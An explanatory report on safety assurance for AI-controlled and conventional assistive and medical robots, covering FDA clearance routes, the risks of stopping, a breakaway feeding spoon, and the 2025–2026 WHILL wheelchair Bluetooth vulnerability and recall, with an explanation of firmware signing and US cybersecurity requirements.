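# Safety assurance for AI-controlled assistive and medical robots used by vulnerable people

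## Assistive robots, the people who rely on them, and how medical devices are regulated

An assistive robot is a powered machine that senses and acts to help a person move, eat, dress or manage daily life. Medical robots do related work in hospitals and clinics, most visibly in surgery. For most of their history, either a person or written rules have controlled these machines. Researchers and some makers now give part of the control to a learned controller, which is software trained on data to produce its responses.

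Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and the maker has to keep both up to date while the system is in use. Assurance is difficult for any software that learns, and more difficult when the user cannot move out of the way after a machine error or cannot leave home without the machine. Most public records of assistive device failures involve devices without a learned controller, so applying any lesson from them to AI control needs separate justification.

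### Kinds of robot and degrees of control

The powered wheelchair, the most familiar of these machines, has a seat, motors and usually a joystick. A powered exoskeleton is a motorised brace. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes it as a prescription device that goes over a person's paralysed or weakened legs and moves one or more of the joints. A feeding arm carries food from a plate to the mouth, and a wheelchair-mounted arm does more general tasks, such as picking up a cup or pushing a door. *WAFFLE* (2025), a paper on robot-assisted feeding, reports that around 3.5 million people in the United States need help with eating. Care robots remind, escort or monitor people, or keep them company. Elsayed (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems*, gives the companion robots Paro and Pepper as examples. A surgical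 robot holds or guides instruments, and the person most exposed to its errors is a patient under anaesthetic.

Robots of the same kind can differ in who controls their movements. Under direct control, each movement follows a command from the user. In Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system, for example, the instruments follow the hands of a surgeon at a console. Users can also use a dial to directly control the SmartDrive MX2+, a motor that attaches to a manual wheelchair and helps turn the wheels. Direct control depends on the electronics transmitting commands correctly. In its recall notice for the dial, *Power Assist Device Recall*, FDA warned that a circuit board fault could cause the motor to keep driving, move without input, lose power or fail to start.

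Under shared control, the person and the software both influence the same movement. In Stryker's Mako system for joint replacement, the surgeon moves the saw by hand, and the robotic arm resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned cut. At home, the user of an intelligent wheelchair steers while the software brakes or turns the chair away from obstacles.

A robot with autonomy within fixed rules carries out a sequence by itself, following steps that its programmers have fully specified. Obi, a feeding robot sold in the United States, is close to this. The user presses one switch to choose a food and another to call for the bite, and the arm runs a set motion to a point that a caregiver has chosen. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a more elaborate research version on the PR2, a two-armed mobile robot. Its software was a finite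 state machine, a fixed list of states with rules for moving from one to the next.

*WAFFLE* describes a learned controller. The person wears sensors, and a trained model uses the readings to estimate when the next bite should come, whether the person is eating alone or with others. In one evaluation, two people with motor impairments used the system with a robot arm that delivered food from the front, either outside the mouth or inside it. The results were good, but two people cannot represent the range of conditions that lead people to need a feeding robot.

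These degrees of control apply to individual functions more than to whole robots. In *WAFFLE*, the model chooses when to give each bite, while any feeding system can supply the arm's path. One robot may therefore combine a learned decision, a scripted motion and a stop button that the user controls directly, and the safety argument has to cover how these parts interact as well as each part.

### When stopping does harm

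Engineers make most machines safe by stopping them, but this may not work for assistive robots. An emergency stop works on a lathe because a stationary lathe is harmless and the operator can step away from it. A stopped assistive robot may still put its user in danger, and the user may be unable to move away. A wheelchair that stops on a level crossing leaves its occupant on the tracks. A care robot that stops in a corridor while guiding a resident with dementia may leave them stranded without anyone knowing.

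In a recall from June 2026, the US wheelchair maker Pride Mobility Products wrote to dealers and customers about reminder messages on its chairs. According to the FDA entry, if the user had chosen "Remind Me Later", the message might reappear while the chair was moving, and the chair might then make an unexpected park-brake stop, with a risk of a fall or injury. If the message appeared while the chair was standing still, the control system might crash and leave the chair not ready to drive. The firm was still investigating the cause. Reminder messages are ordinary software, not a learned controller, but a sudden stop can throw a person forward in the same way if a model triggers it after losing confidence in its camera image.

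The agency had recognised the problem for exoskeletons years earlier. FDA's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* lists "device stoppage" and "unintended movement" together in its table of risks, as examples of the same malfunction. The measures against it include clinical testing, user training, software hazard analysis, and tests of the battery and water resistance. Another safeguard was a trained companion who could catch the user. In undated slides, FDA staff listed two exoskeletons for community use by people with spinal cord injuries at certain levels, on condition that such a companion supervised.

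Feeding is the hardest case. Many feeding robots hold the food in front of the face and let the user lean forward to take it. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2025) points out that this is tiring or impossible for people with severely limited neck and upper-body movement. Researchers have therefore begun to study robots that place the food inside the mouth. If such a robot freezes while doing this, it leaves a utensil between the teeth of someone who may be unable to turn away or call out.

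When its monitor detected an anomaly, the 2019 PR2 system halted and then drew its arm back to the starting pose, which could itself be risky if the user had closed their teeth on the spoon. The robot also had a run-stop button that cut power to the motors, and a full-screen stop button for users who could not reach or press the physical one. The researchers had adjusted the monitor to avoid false alarms during the study because an experimenter was always standing by to stop the robot, but there would be no experimenter at home.

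Chang, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, developed a mechanical safeguard for when software does not respond in time. They 3D-printed a holder for an ordinary spoon, with a slot that concentrates stress so that the holder snaps there. The holder had to withstand 25 newtons in normal use, a threshold they set by measuring the force of scooping uncooked black beans and applying a safety factor of 2.5. It had to break at 65 newtons, the most force that the standard for collaborative robots permits against a human face.

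They then dropped holders onto a force sensor, raising the height one centimetre at a time until one broke. From there they worked back down through that last centimetre in 0.2-centimetre steps, with three trials at each height. With a slot one millimetre deep and three layers of plastic in the printed wall, every holder stayed intact when dropped from 4.2 centimetres, at an average peak force of 63.2 newtons. At 4.4 centimetres two broke and the third stayed intact at 65.0 newtons, and at 4.6 centimetres all of them broke. A deeper slot lowered the breaking force to between 45 and 53 newtons, which might suit a user with a lower pain threshold.

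The design needs no sensor or model to work, so it would protect users equally well whether the controller is learned or scripted. However, the researchers acknowledge that the true breaking force is slightly higher than the figure they recorded, which puts the chosen design a little over the permitted maximum. They designed it for sudden blows and did not address slow squeezing. They tested it on a rig, without people, and a spoon that has snapped off may still be in the user's mouth.

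### The word "vulnerable"

Engineers use the word "vulnerable" freely. Chang and colleagues write of robots working close to "vulnerable users", and the international standard on risk management for medical devices mentions risks "directed at a vulnerable group within society". Some disability advocates object to the word, arguing that it presents a person's circumstances as a personal trait. A wheelchair user is in danger at a kerb because somebody built it without a ramp or sold a chair that stops without warning, and calling the user vulnerable hides the builder's or seller's part in the danger. Advocates also object that others have long used the label to justify making decisions on disabled people's behalf. In 2011 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended that social care law replace "vulnerable adult" with "adult at risk".

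The second complaint applies directly to robots, because a safety feature can also be a restriction. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a robot meant to find nursing-home residents, remind them of a therapy appointment and walk them there. They interviewed residents, staff and relatives, and found that people's values conflicted. In earlier work that they review, views also differed between groups. Kim and colleagues asked medical staff and caregivers about an older person who wants no camera in the bathroom, though the camera would detect a fall. The medical staff leaned towards respecting the refusal at once, while the caregivers saw the watching as part of their duty. Participants in other focus groups, which included older adults, agreed that autonomy should come before the other values, except where safety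 was at risk. If designers decide when safety is at risk, that exception is broad enough to cancel the priority given to autonomy.

Here, "vulnerable user" means a person who, because of their condition or situation, cannot readily notice, stop or escape a device's error, or manage without the device. This includes surgical patients, who may have no disability. It excludes many disabled people in many situations, such as a wheelchair user with good hand control who is testing a new chair in a showroom with her old one beside her. The term implies nothing about a person's capacity to choose which risks to take.

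### How a device reaches the US market

FDA sorts devices into about 1,700 generic types and assigns each type to one of three classes based on its intended use and risk (FDA, *Classify Your Medical Device*). All three classes are subject to general controls, which include registering the factory, listing the product, labelling it properly and following good manufacturing practice. Special controls are extra requirements for one type of device, such as particular tests or warnings.

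| Device class | Risk | Controls | Usual route to market | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | General | Most types need no premarket review | Elastic bandage |
| II | Moderate | General and special | 510(k) clearance | Powered wheelchair, powered exoskeleton |
| III | High | General, plus premarket approval | Premarket approval (PMA) | Heart valve |

In a 510(k), named after a section of the statute, the maker notifies FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and shows that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), a report for the US Congress, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, with data showing that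 it performs comparably. In 2017 FDA cleared 3,173 devices this way, 82% of the devices it cleared or approved that year.

A 510(k) usually needs no clinical trial. In FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft guidance, the agency wrote that laboratory and bench data are enough in many cases, and that demanding clinical data where they are unnecessary would conflict with its legal duty to choose the least burdensome means. It described four situations in which it may ask for clinical data:

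- the new device has different indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for);
- its technology differs from the predicate's;
- non-clinical tests cannot settle whether the two are equivalent;
- a new or increased risk has come to light in the predicate.

Replacing a joystick controller with a learned one would arguably count as a difference in technology, but FDA makes that judgement, and the draft is not binding. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the topic among planned publications.

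Human factors testing, in which intended users try the device so the maker can see what errors they make, does not count as clinical data under that draft. According to *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* (Lenz, 2026), FDA issued separate final guidance on this testing on 29 May 2026, after years of asking for such tests without making clear which types of 510(k) device needed them. For a feeding arm or a wheelchair, these tests may be the only premarket evidence from people who resemble the eventual users.

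Critics of the 510(k) route object that FDA may never have assessed the safety of the predicate itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* noted in 2016. A chain of equivalence can run back to a product sold before the device law of 1976. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, concluded in 2011 that the route did not evaluate devices thoroughly for safety and effectiveness. FDA answered in 2018 with a list of reforms, which included ending the use of more than 1,000 devices as predicates. Defenders of the route argue mainly that it preserves access to devices. If each new model of wheelchair needed a trial, some would cost more and others would never reach the people who need them.

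A device with no predicate falls into Class III automatically, even if its risk is modest. Through the De Novo route, the maker can ask FDA to place the new type in Class I or II instead. Once FDA agrees, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. Powered exoskeletons entered Class II this way in June 2014. FDA (2015) recorded the decision in a Federal Register order that requires every later 510(k) for an exoskeleton to meet the special controls. FDA lists clinical testing among the measures against the main risks, so exoskeletons are an exception to the general rule about trials. FDA can therefore require evidence from patients under the 510(k) route by writing that requirement into the classification.

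Premarket approval is the strictest route. The maker of a Class III device has to supply valid scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, and FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* says this always includes clinical evidence. Of the devices that makers had listed with the agency in fiscal year 2016, only about 1% had gone through premarket approval, 35% had gone through the 510(k) process, and 63% were exempt from review. Makers of devices with software that can connect to the internet also have cybersecurity duties. The European Union has its own device categories. Some care robots may not have to go through any of these routes, because a machine that only reminds and escorts people may have no medical purpose in law.

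### After the sale

A recall is a maker's correction or removal of a device that breaks the law, usually because it is defective or a risk to health. Makers nearly always act on their own initiative. FDA then grades the recall from Class I, the most serious, to Class III. Device classes run the other way, with Class I the lowest risk. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines Class I recalls as those with a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death, Class II as those with a temporary or reversible problem or a slight chance of a serious one, and Class III as those where the device is unlikely to cause any injury. The grade depends more on the harm a device could still cause than on the harm already recorded. For example, the SmartDrive dial recall was Class I, although FDA had counted 13 injuries and no deaths.

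A recall also doesn't always mean that people should stop using the product. For implants, companies often ask doctors to weigh the risk of removing the device against the risk of leaving it in place. A person who has only one wheelchair faces a comparable choice when they receive a recall letter about its brakes.

FDA learns of problems with devices partly through adverse event reports. A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes also have reporting duties, but reporting is voluntary for people at home and the relatives who look after them. FDA receives over two million reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. A report does not prove that the device caused the event, and many events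 go unreported.

The international standards body ISO (2019) defines residual risk in its standard 14971 as "risk remaining after risk control measures have been implemented", where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The breakaway spoon protects against a hard blow to the face from the robot's arm, but the residual risk includes slow pressure, blows just under the breaking force, and the loose spoon, which the safety measure itself introduces. The standard has a clause on risks that arise from risk control measures, and it also applies to an automatic stop, since stopping can create new risks.

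ISO requires makers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable, and it leaves the decision to use a device in a particular clinical procedure to others. The maker therefore makes the first judgement about a risk that the user will live with. Without the device, many users would have to stay in bed or wait for someone to come and feed them. These users are dependent on the device, meaning that they rely on it so much that losing it is itself a harm. A maker who counts only the injuries a robot might cause leaves out the harm to these users when the robot is switched off.

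## The WHILL powered wheelchair recall, 2025–2026

The Tokyo company WHILL makes powered wheelchairs that owners can drive with a joystick or a phone. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed that a stranger within Bluetooth range could take control of two of the models. WHILL has reported no injuries or attacks on customers. The repair took six months, and for about three of them owners could avoid the flaw only by giving up the chair's wireless functions.

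A person steers each chair directly, with no trained model in control. The case is therefore evidence about wireless links, software updates and the 510(k) route, not about how a learned controller behaves. A wheelchair with a learned controller would probably also have a wireless link and regular updates, and might depend on them more.

### The chairs and their first clearances

The Model C2 weighs 116 pounds and has a top speed of 5 miles an hour. When the user lets go of the joystick, electromagnetic brakes stop the chair. A phone app connects to the chair over Bluetooth Low Energy, with a range of about 10 metres. The owner can use the app to drive the chair remotely, change its speed and acceleration settings, lock it when it is not in use, and install new firmware, the software stored in the chair. If the joystick and the app send commands at the same time, the joystick takes priority.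 The Model F is a lighter, folding chair with the same app functions.

The FDA cleared the Model C2 on 9 November 2021, less than four weeks after receiving the submission. The clearance file, republished by the consultancy Innolitics as *K213383 · Whill, Inc. · ITI · Nov 9, 2021 · Physical Medicine*, lists an earlier WHILL chair, the Model M, as the predicate. Because the C2 added a wireless function, WHILL also compared it with the e-motion M25, another maker's product that already had a phone app. The comparison covered app functions, radio frequencies, operating distance and radio tests. It can show that the link works and does not disturb other equipment, but not who is able to use it.

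The Model C2 then became the predicate for Model F, which FDA cleared on 7 June 2022 according to Innolitics' *K221438 · Whill, Inc. · ITI · Jun 7, 2022 · Physical Medicine*. An outside reviewer examined both submissions under an FDA programme, and neither contained clinical data. A weakness in the C2's wireless link could therefore carry over to Model F without anyone having to check for it again.

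### What the researchers did and what CISA published

QED Secure Solutions, a cybersecurity firm, made the discovery through its yearly staff hackathon, in which its researchers buy a product and spend a week or two trying to break into it. In 2025 they chose a WHILL chair. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Expose WHILL Wheelchair Safety Risks via Remote Hacking*, they steered it with a keyboard and a game controller, and drove it faster than its remote control was meant to allow. SecurityWeek's reporter watched a video in which the chair went off a flight of stairs at high speed.

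The firm reported the flaw to CISA, which published it on 30 December as CVE-2025-14346 in *WHILL Model C2 Electric Wheelchairs and Model F Power Chairs* (2025). The chairs did not enforce authentication for Bluetooth connections, so an attacker within range could pair with one without a password or any action by the user. The attacker could then send movement commands, override the chair's speed restrictions and change its configuration profiles. CISA listed every version of both models as affected.

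CISA scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10, or "critical", on the common scale for software vulnerabilities. The score is the sum of 3.9 for how easily someone can exploit the flaw and 5.9 for the damage to the system. The record at GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, shows that the scorers set the attack route to "network", which is for attacks that can come from anywhere on the internet. A separate setting, "adjacent", is for attacks that need physical closeness, such as Bluetooth range. With that setting, the ease-of-exploitation part falls to about 2.8 and the total to 8.8, which is rated "high".

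The lower figure would arguably be more accurate, but neither figure measures the danger to the person in the chair. The damage part of the score counts only the system's loss of secrecy, correct operation and availability. A newer version of the scale, on which the same flaw scores 9.3, has an optional field for physical safety, but the scorers left it undefined, so a flaw in a wheelchair could still receive the same score as one in an office printer.

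The advisory's general advice also suited the product poorly. CISA recommended keeping control systems off the internet, placing them behind firewalls and using virtual private networks for remote access. These measures are meant for factory or hospital networks and do not protect a person whose wheelchair accepts Bluetooth commands on a pavement.

The usual safety checks did not find this flaw. FDA had cleared both chairs, and WHILL later reported that it had received no complaints or adverse events. Adverse event reports can reveal a flaw only after it has affected somebody, so they are a poor way to find a security weakness that nobody has yet exploited. Outsiders found this one because they happened to choose these chairs. Billy Rios, QED's co-founder, told SecurityWeek that FDA was probably unaware that the chairs lacked strong authentication, encryption and firmware code signing, which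 verifies that new firmware comes from the maker.

### Why the December fixes were not enough

WHILL released three changes on 29 December, the day before the advisory. CISA describes them as follows:

- the firmware prevents unauthorised changes to the chair's speed profiles from the app;
- the chair refuses an unlock command from the app or the smart key, an electronic key fob, while it is moving;
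- the app stores its configuration files in a binary format, which makes them harder to read.

The first two changes limit what someone can do after connecting. Protecting the speed profiles addresses one of the abuses CISA had described, and the unlock rule blocks one command in one situation. The file format is a form of concealment that slows down someone studying the app but does not stop anyone from connecting. None of the three would make the chair check who was connecting. As CISA describes them, they also would not stop a stranger from sending movement commands, which was the most dangerous part of the flaw.

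Rios told SecurityWeek that WHILL had not given his team the update, so they could not check whether it blocked their attack.

WHILL's *Notice* (2026) of 12 January told customers that the company had recently addressed a "theoretical" vulnerability and had "promptly mitigated" the issue. The word "theoretical" is partly defensible, since nobody had reported an attack on a customer and the vulnerability record lists no known exploitation, but the researchers had already driven a real chair without permission. The claim of prompt mitigation is harder to defend, because ten weeks later WHILL asked the owners of both models to turn off the wireless link.

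### Turning Bluetooth off

On 23 March 2026 WHILL's *Voluntary Safety Notice* (2026) announced a new firmware version that disabled Bluetooth. In a more serious tone than in January, WHILL wrote that an unauthorised person could reach the app's functions, including remote control and firmware updates, and that this could cause serious injury or death. It listed stairs, a cliff and a public road as places where unexpected movement would be most dangerous, whether or not anyone was in the chair. CISA reissued its advisory as "Update A" the next day (CISA, 2026).

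The joystick takes priority over the app, which offers some protection here, although WHILL did not mention this in the notice. It only helps a person who is in the chair, has a hand on the joystick and reacts in time. A user with slow or limited hand movement may not manage that at the top of a staircase, and nobody is at the joystick if an empty chair rolls towards someone.

Switching off the link was a sound emergency measure because it left strangers nothing to connect to. The chair could still drive and brake, but it lost remote control, the smart key and the connection to the app. For many owners this was a minor inconvenience, but a person who lives alone and uses the phone to bring the chair to the bedside would lose a means of getting up. WHILL did not discuss such users in the notice, though it did advise owners to choose their preferred driving mode (Eco, Standard or Sport) before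 updating.

### The recall grade and the number of chairs

The March notice was also the first in which WHILL told customers that this was a recall. FDA's record, in the copy published as AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1827-2026*, dates the start of the Model F recall to 29 December 2025, the day of the first fixes. It gives the grade as Class I and the report date as 6 May 2026. The dates differ because FDA opens a record when the firm acts and grades the recall later. Such gaps can be long. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MS Corpus Power Wheelchair* (2026) records a recall that the firm started in June 2025 and FDA posted in July 2026.

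The FDA gave Model F the highest grade although no one had been hurt, because the grade reflects potential harm. The delay left owners without an official grade to compare with WHILL's own description of the problem for more than four months after the recall began. For part of that time, WHILL described the problem as "theoretical".

The Model C2 has a separate recall record. ClaimWatch's *WHILL, INC.: WHILL Model C2*, an unofficial copy, lists 4,685 affected chairs and gives no grade. Since WHILL issued the same warning and instructions for both models, a different grade for the C2 would be surprising. The record lists distribution only to Kansas, presumably to a distributor, while CISA lists the product as deployed worldwide, so the figure may leave out chairs sold in other countries. The copy of the Model F record doesn't give the number of affected chairs.

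### A security fix compared with an insecure chair

To restore Bluetooth, WHILL submitted a 510(k) for a corrected Model C2. The FDA received it on 10 April and cleared it as K261175 on 12 June, 63 days later. The predicate was the 2021 Model C2, which had the flaw.

FDA (2026) published WHILL's summary of the submission with the clearance letter. Most of the summary's comparison of the two chairs covers other changes in the same submission: two new batteries, a charger with a USB-C port and a backrest mounting system. Security takes up one row of a long table and a short note, in which WHILL wrote that the new chair's security was "much improved" and also that the two chairs were substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness.

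The two statements are compatible because a substantially equivalent device may be better than its predicate. But the predicate sets the standard. When the predicate accepts commands from any stranger, a new chair passes the comparison whether it blocks some strangers or all of them, so the comparison cannot show that the new protection is good enough. FDA may have asked for more than the comparison, since section 524B of the device law, which came after the chair's 2021 clearance, now requires cybersecurity evidence for many connected devices.

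The table lists the old chair's Bluetooth security as "Mode 0, Level 1" and the new chair's as "Mode 1, Level 3". In the Bluetooth standard, Mode 1 is the Low Energy mode that protects a connection by encryption, and it has four levels.

| Mode 1 level | Does pairing check the other device? | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes, with a stronger method of agreeing keys | Yes, with full-length keys |

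The standard has no Low Energy mode numbered 0. WHILL probably meant that the old chair had no security at all, which would match CISA's description. Level 3 adds the missing authentication by requiring the two devices to verify each other when they pair, for example with a code that appears on one and that the owner enters on the other. Level 2 would have encrypted the traffic but still let a stranger pair. Level 3 allows an older method of agreeing keys that protects less well against eavesdropping during pairing, and Level 4 does not. WHILL did not explain in the summary why it chose Level 3, or which method the chair uses.

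The tests in the summary cover stability, braking, speed, range, strength, climate, obstacle climbing, electromagnetic compatibility, the batteries and chargers, and skin contact. WHILL also reported verifying the software under the usual standard for medical device software. It tested the radio for compliance with US emissions rules and checked that the chair works near other chairs and other devices on the same frequencies. The second radio test concerns accidental interference, so a chair can pass it and still accept any command a stranger sends.

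No test in the summary is labeled as a cybersecurity test. The obvious one would be an attempt to connect without permission, which should fail. Such a test may well be part of the software verification or the full submission, which FDA does not publish. The public evidence that the flaw is gone consists of a changed table entry and WHILL's statement that security has improved.

The table also contains errors. It lists an aluminium frame for the new chair and a steel frame for the old one but marks them "Same", and the 2021 file describes the old frame as aluminium. It also identifies the radio by the number of a different wireless standard, one used in Zigbee home devices. These errors make the summary weaker evidence, though they do not mean that the fix is faulty.

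### How Model F received the fix

The clearance letter names only the Model C2, but WHILL's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), dated 29 June, cites K261175 as the clearance for the new firmware on both models. Model F has its own 510(k), and its entry in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database records no predetermined change control plan. FDA authorises such plans in advance, and they allow a maker to carry out specified changes without a new submission. WHILL therefore could not have relied on one for Model F.

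WHILL may have decided that the Model F change needed no submission. FDA's guidance on software changes, which the clearance letter cites, generally allows a maker to document a change internally if it only strengthens cybersecurity and affects nothing else. The C2 case was different because that submission also included new batteries. Alternatively, FDA may have accepted evidence from the C2 for both chairs without naming Model F in the letter. The question can't be settled from WHILL's notice, and a Model F owner who looks up the clearance number will find a document about a different chair.

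The guidance is also relevant to the delay. Requiring a new 510(k) for every security fix would leave users exposed during FDA's review, but exempting all fixes would let a maker change the firmware that drives the motors without outside scrutiny, and a mistake there could hurt more people than the original flaw. In this case the wait clearly burdened owners, who spent 98 days between the notice that disabled Bluetooth and the notice that restored it.

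### How signing and authentication protect an update

The app sends firmware to the chair over Bluetooth, so the correction for the insecure link had to travel over that same link. Encryption and pairing protect the link, but update integrity requires more. It means assurance that an update comes from the maker, is unaltered, installs completely and can be undone or recovered from. Code signing deals with the origin and the alteration of the file, and it works in steps:

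1. The maker creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and writes the public key into each chair at the factory, in memory that an ordinary update cannot overwrite.
2. When an update is ready, the maker runs the file through a function that produces a short string, the hash. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.
3. The maker uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and attaches the signature to the file.
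4. The phone downloads both and passes them to the chair.
5. The chair's processor computes the hash again from the file it has received, and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If they do not match, the chair rejects the file and keeps its existing firmware.
6. The processor also compares version numbers and refuses an older version. Without this rule an attacker could install a genuine but outdated file in order to bring back a known flaw.
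7. Each time the chair starts, the processor repeats the signature check before running the firmware.

The chair has to carry out the check itself. If only the app did so, an attacker could avoid it by using different software.

An authenticated connection protects the commands. During pairing, the phone and the chair agree on secret keys, and the owner's code confirms that no third device has taken the place of either one. Both devices then use the keys to encrypt each message and add a short tag that nobody without the keys can produce. The chair discards a "drive forward" message that lacks a valid tag.

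A powered wheelchair needs both signed firmware and a secure connection. If WHILL had only signed its firmware, a stranger could not have replaced it but could still have driven the chair. A secure connection alone keeps out a stranger on the street, but anyone who gains control of the owner's phone or WHILL's download server could install a fake update. Rios had reported that both protections were missing. WHILL describes the new connection as secure and encrypted, but neither the 510(k) summary nor its notices to customers mention code signing.

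The same reasoning applies to a chair with a learned controller, because an attacker who can send accepted commands or replace the software does not need to know how the controller makes decisions. The maker must also sign the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it steers, because somebody could swap them without touching the rest of the program. A valid signature shows only who issued the model, not whether it drives as safely as the one it replaced, and nothing in the WHILL case helps to establish that.

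WHILL also operates autonomous wheelchair services, for example in airports, and stated in both its January and March notices that the flaw did not affect them. No independent test has confirmed this, since Rios told SecurityWeek that his team had not yet tested the autonomous model. Outside researchers may find these chairs harder to examine, because anyone can buy a Model C2 without a prescription and take it apart, while a chair that an operator keeps for passengers may never be sold.

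### What owners had to do

Owners had to install the correction themselves. For the March update they needed a smartphone or tablet, a data connection, the WHILL app and an account. First-time app users also had to register the chair with a code or password from a label. On the Model C2, WHILL taped the label to the seat pan, under the cushion, so a person who cannot stand would have to transfer out of the chair to reach it or ask somebody else to look. For the Model F, the label came in the bag with the user manual, and an owner who had lost the label had to remove the battery to find a serial number before calling customer support.

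The installation could take up to 20 minutes, during which the owner had to keep the phone near the chair, the app open and the chair switched on. WHILL did not state in the notice whether the chair could be driven during the installation, or what to do if it stopped halfway. Updates sometimes fail during installation, so a person sitting in their only wheelchair has good reason to ask about this before starting.

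Restoring Bluetooth in June took more work. An owner whose chair no longer connected to the app had to remove the battery, which weighs about six pounds, wait ten seconds and put it back. The owner then had to hold down two buttons on the controller while pressing the power button, scroll through a menu to "B1", select it with the horn button and press the power button again. Another firmware update of up to 20 minutes followed. People often use a powered wheelchair because their strength or hand control is limited, so some may be unable to hold two buttons while pressing a third.

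The sequence carries another risk that WHILL did not point out. Bluetooth has to be on for the chair to receive the new firmware, and until that firmware is installed, the chair presumably still has the old, unprotected connection. An owner who completes the menu steps but puts off the update has therefore reopened the flaw. In a safer design, the chair would accept only a signed firmware file until the new version was installed.

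WHILL warned in both notices that a chair without the update would remain vulnerable but keep working normally, including its Bluetooth, so an owner who missed the letters would notice nothing wrong. Because the chairs are sold over the counter, there may be no clinician or therapist who knows who owns one and can follow up. In January WHILL encouraged owners to keep their chairs up to date, but in June it wrote that they "must update the firmware" to operate the chairs safely. None of the notices gives the number of chairs that owners had updated, so nobody can tell how much of the risk remains.

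WHILL's *Notice* (2026) reached customers in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region on 31 July, a month after the US notice. It offers version 3.02 for the Model C2, up from 3.00 in the June notice, and version 3.01 for the Model F, and gives a typical installation time of around 10 minutes. The C2 update also makes the chair compatible with a new long-range battery. That may persuade owners who would ignore a security notice to install the update, but those who want only the security fix have to accept the battery changes too.

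## The cybersecurity evidence US law requires before a device is sold

The corrected wheelchair that WHILL submitted in April 2026 had to meet a law that did not exist when FDA cleared the original. Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 29 December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. Since then, anyone seeking FDA clearance or approval for a connected device has had to submit evidence about its cybersecurity. Section 524B has no provisions specific to learned controllers, so its value for them depends on how closely a trained model resembles other software.

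### Which devices count

The U.S. Code section *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that includes software the maker has validated, installed or authorised, "has the ability to connect to the internet", and has technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

A wheelchair whose only wireless link is Bluetooth meets the second condition under FDA's guidance document *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, even though Bluetooth is a short-range radio and not the internet. The agency counts any device that can reach the internet by any means, whether or not the maker intended it. Its examples include Bluetooth, Bluetooth Low Energy, and a USB port that a technician uses only briefly during a service.

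This reading is easy to defend for a chair that pairs with a phone, because the phone is online and passes firmware from the maker's server to the chair. It is harder to defend for a device that communicates only with its own remote control. The maker could argue that such a device lacks the ability to connect to the internet in any ordinary sense, and the guidance would not bind a court. But few makers are likely to try, because their product would be waiting for clearance during the dispute.

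### What the statute demands

Before selling a device, the maker must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address, "in a reasonable time", vulnerabilities that emerge after sale. The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which an outside researcher reports a flaw privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the two then make the flaw public.

The maker must also run processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems, including the maker's own update servers, are secure, and must make patches available. It must patch "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle that it can justify, and critical vulnerabilities that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible. Congress set no number of days for either. FDA suggests basing the regular cycle on risk, so a connected thermometer could justify a longer cycle than a surgical robot.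 The statute requires the maker to offer patches but not to ensure that anyone installs them, which is a limitation when the owner needs another person's physical help to do so.

The third item is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the product's software components, including commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf ones. Most devices contain code that the maker did not write, such as an operating system or a Bluetooth library. When someone publishes a flaw in one version of a library, the maker can search its SBOMs to see which products contain that version. FDA cites SweynTooth, a group of flaws in widely used components that raised safety concerns about many kinds of device. An SBOM helps only with flaws that somebody has already tied to a named component. It would probably not have exposed the missing authentication in the WHILL chairs, since every component on the list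 could have been sound.

FDA may add further requirements by regulation, though it does not have to. Everything else that it asks for is advice.

### What FDA recommends

The February guidance replaced a version from June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper in *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the revision was mainly meant to match FDA's new quality management regulation, and the guidance mandates no specific technical measures. A maker may use another approach that satisfies the law, but it must still persuade the same reviewers that its device is reasonably secure, so the guidance has more influence than its legal status suggests.

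| Item | Statute | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability plan | Mandatory | Suggests contents, such as responsible staff, sources to watch and a patch timeline |
| Patches | Mandatory | Suggests measuring how quickly patches reach devices in use |
| SBOM | Mandatory | Suggests a machine-readable format, with an end-of-support date for each component |
| Threat model | No mention | Recommended |
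| Security architecture | No mention | Recommended, as a set of diagrams with explanations |
| Security testing | No mention | Recommended, including attempts to break in |
| Security labelling | No mention | Recommended, in terms that the user can understand |

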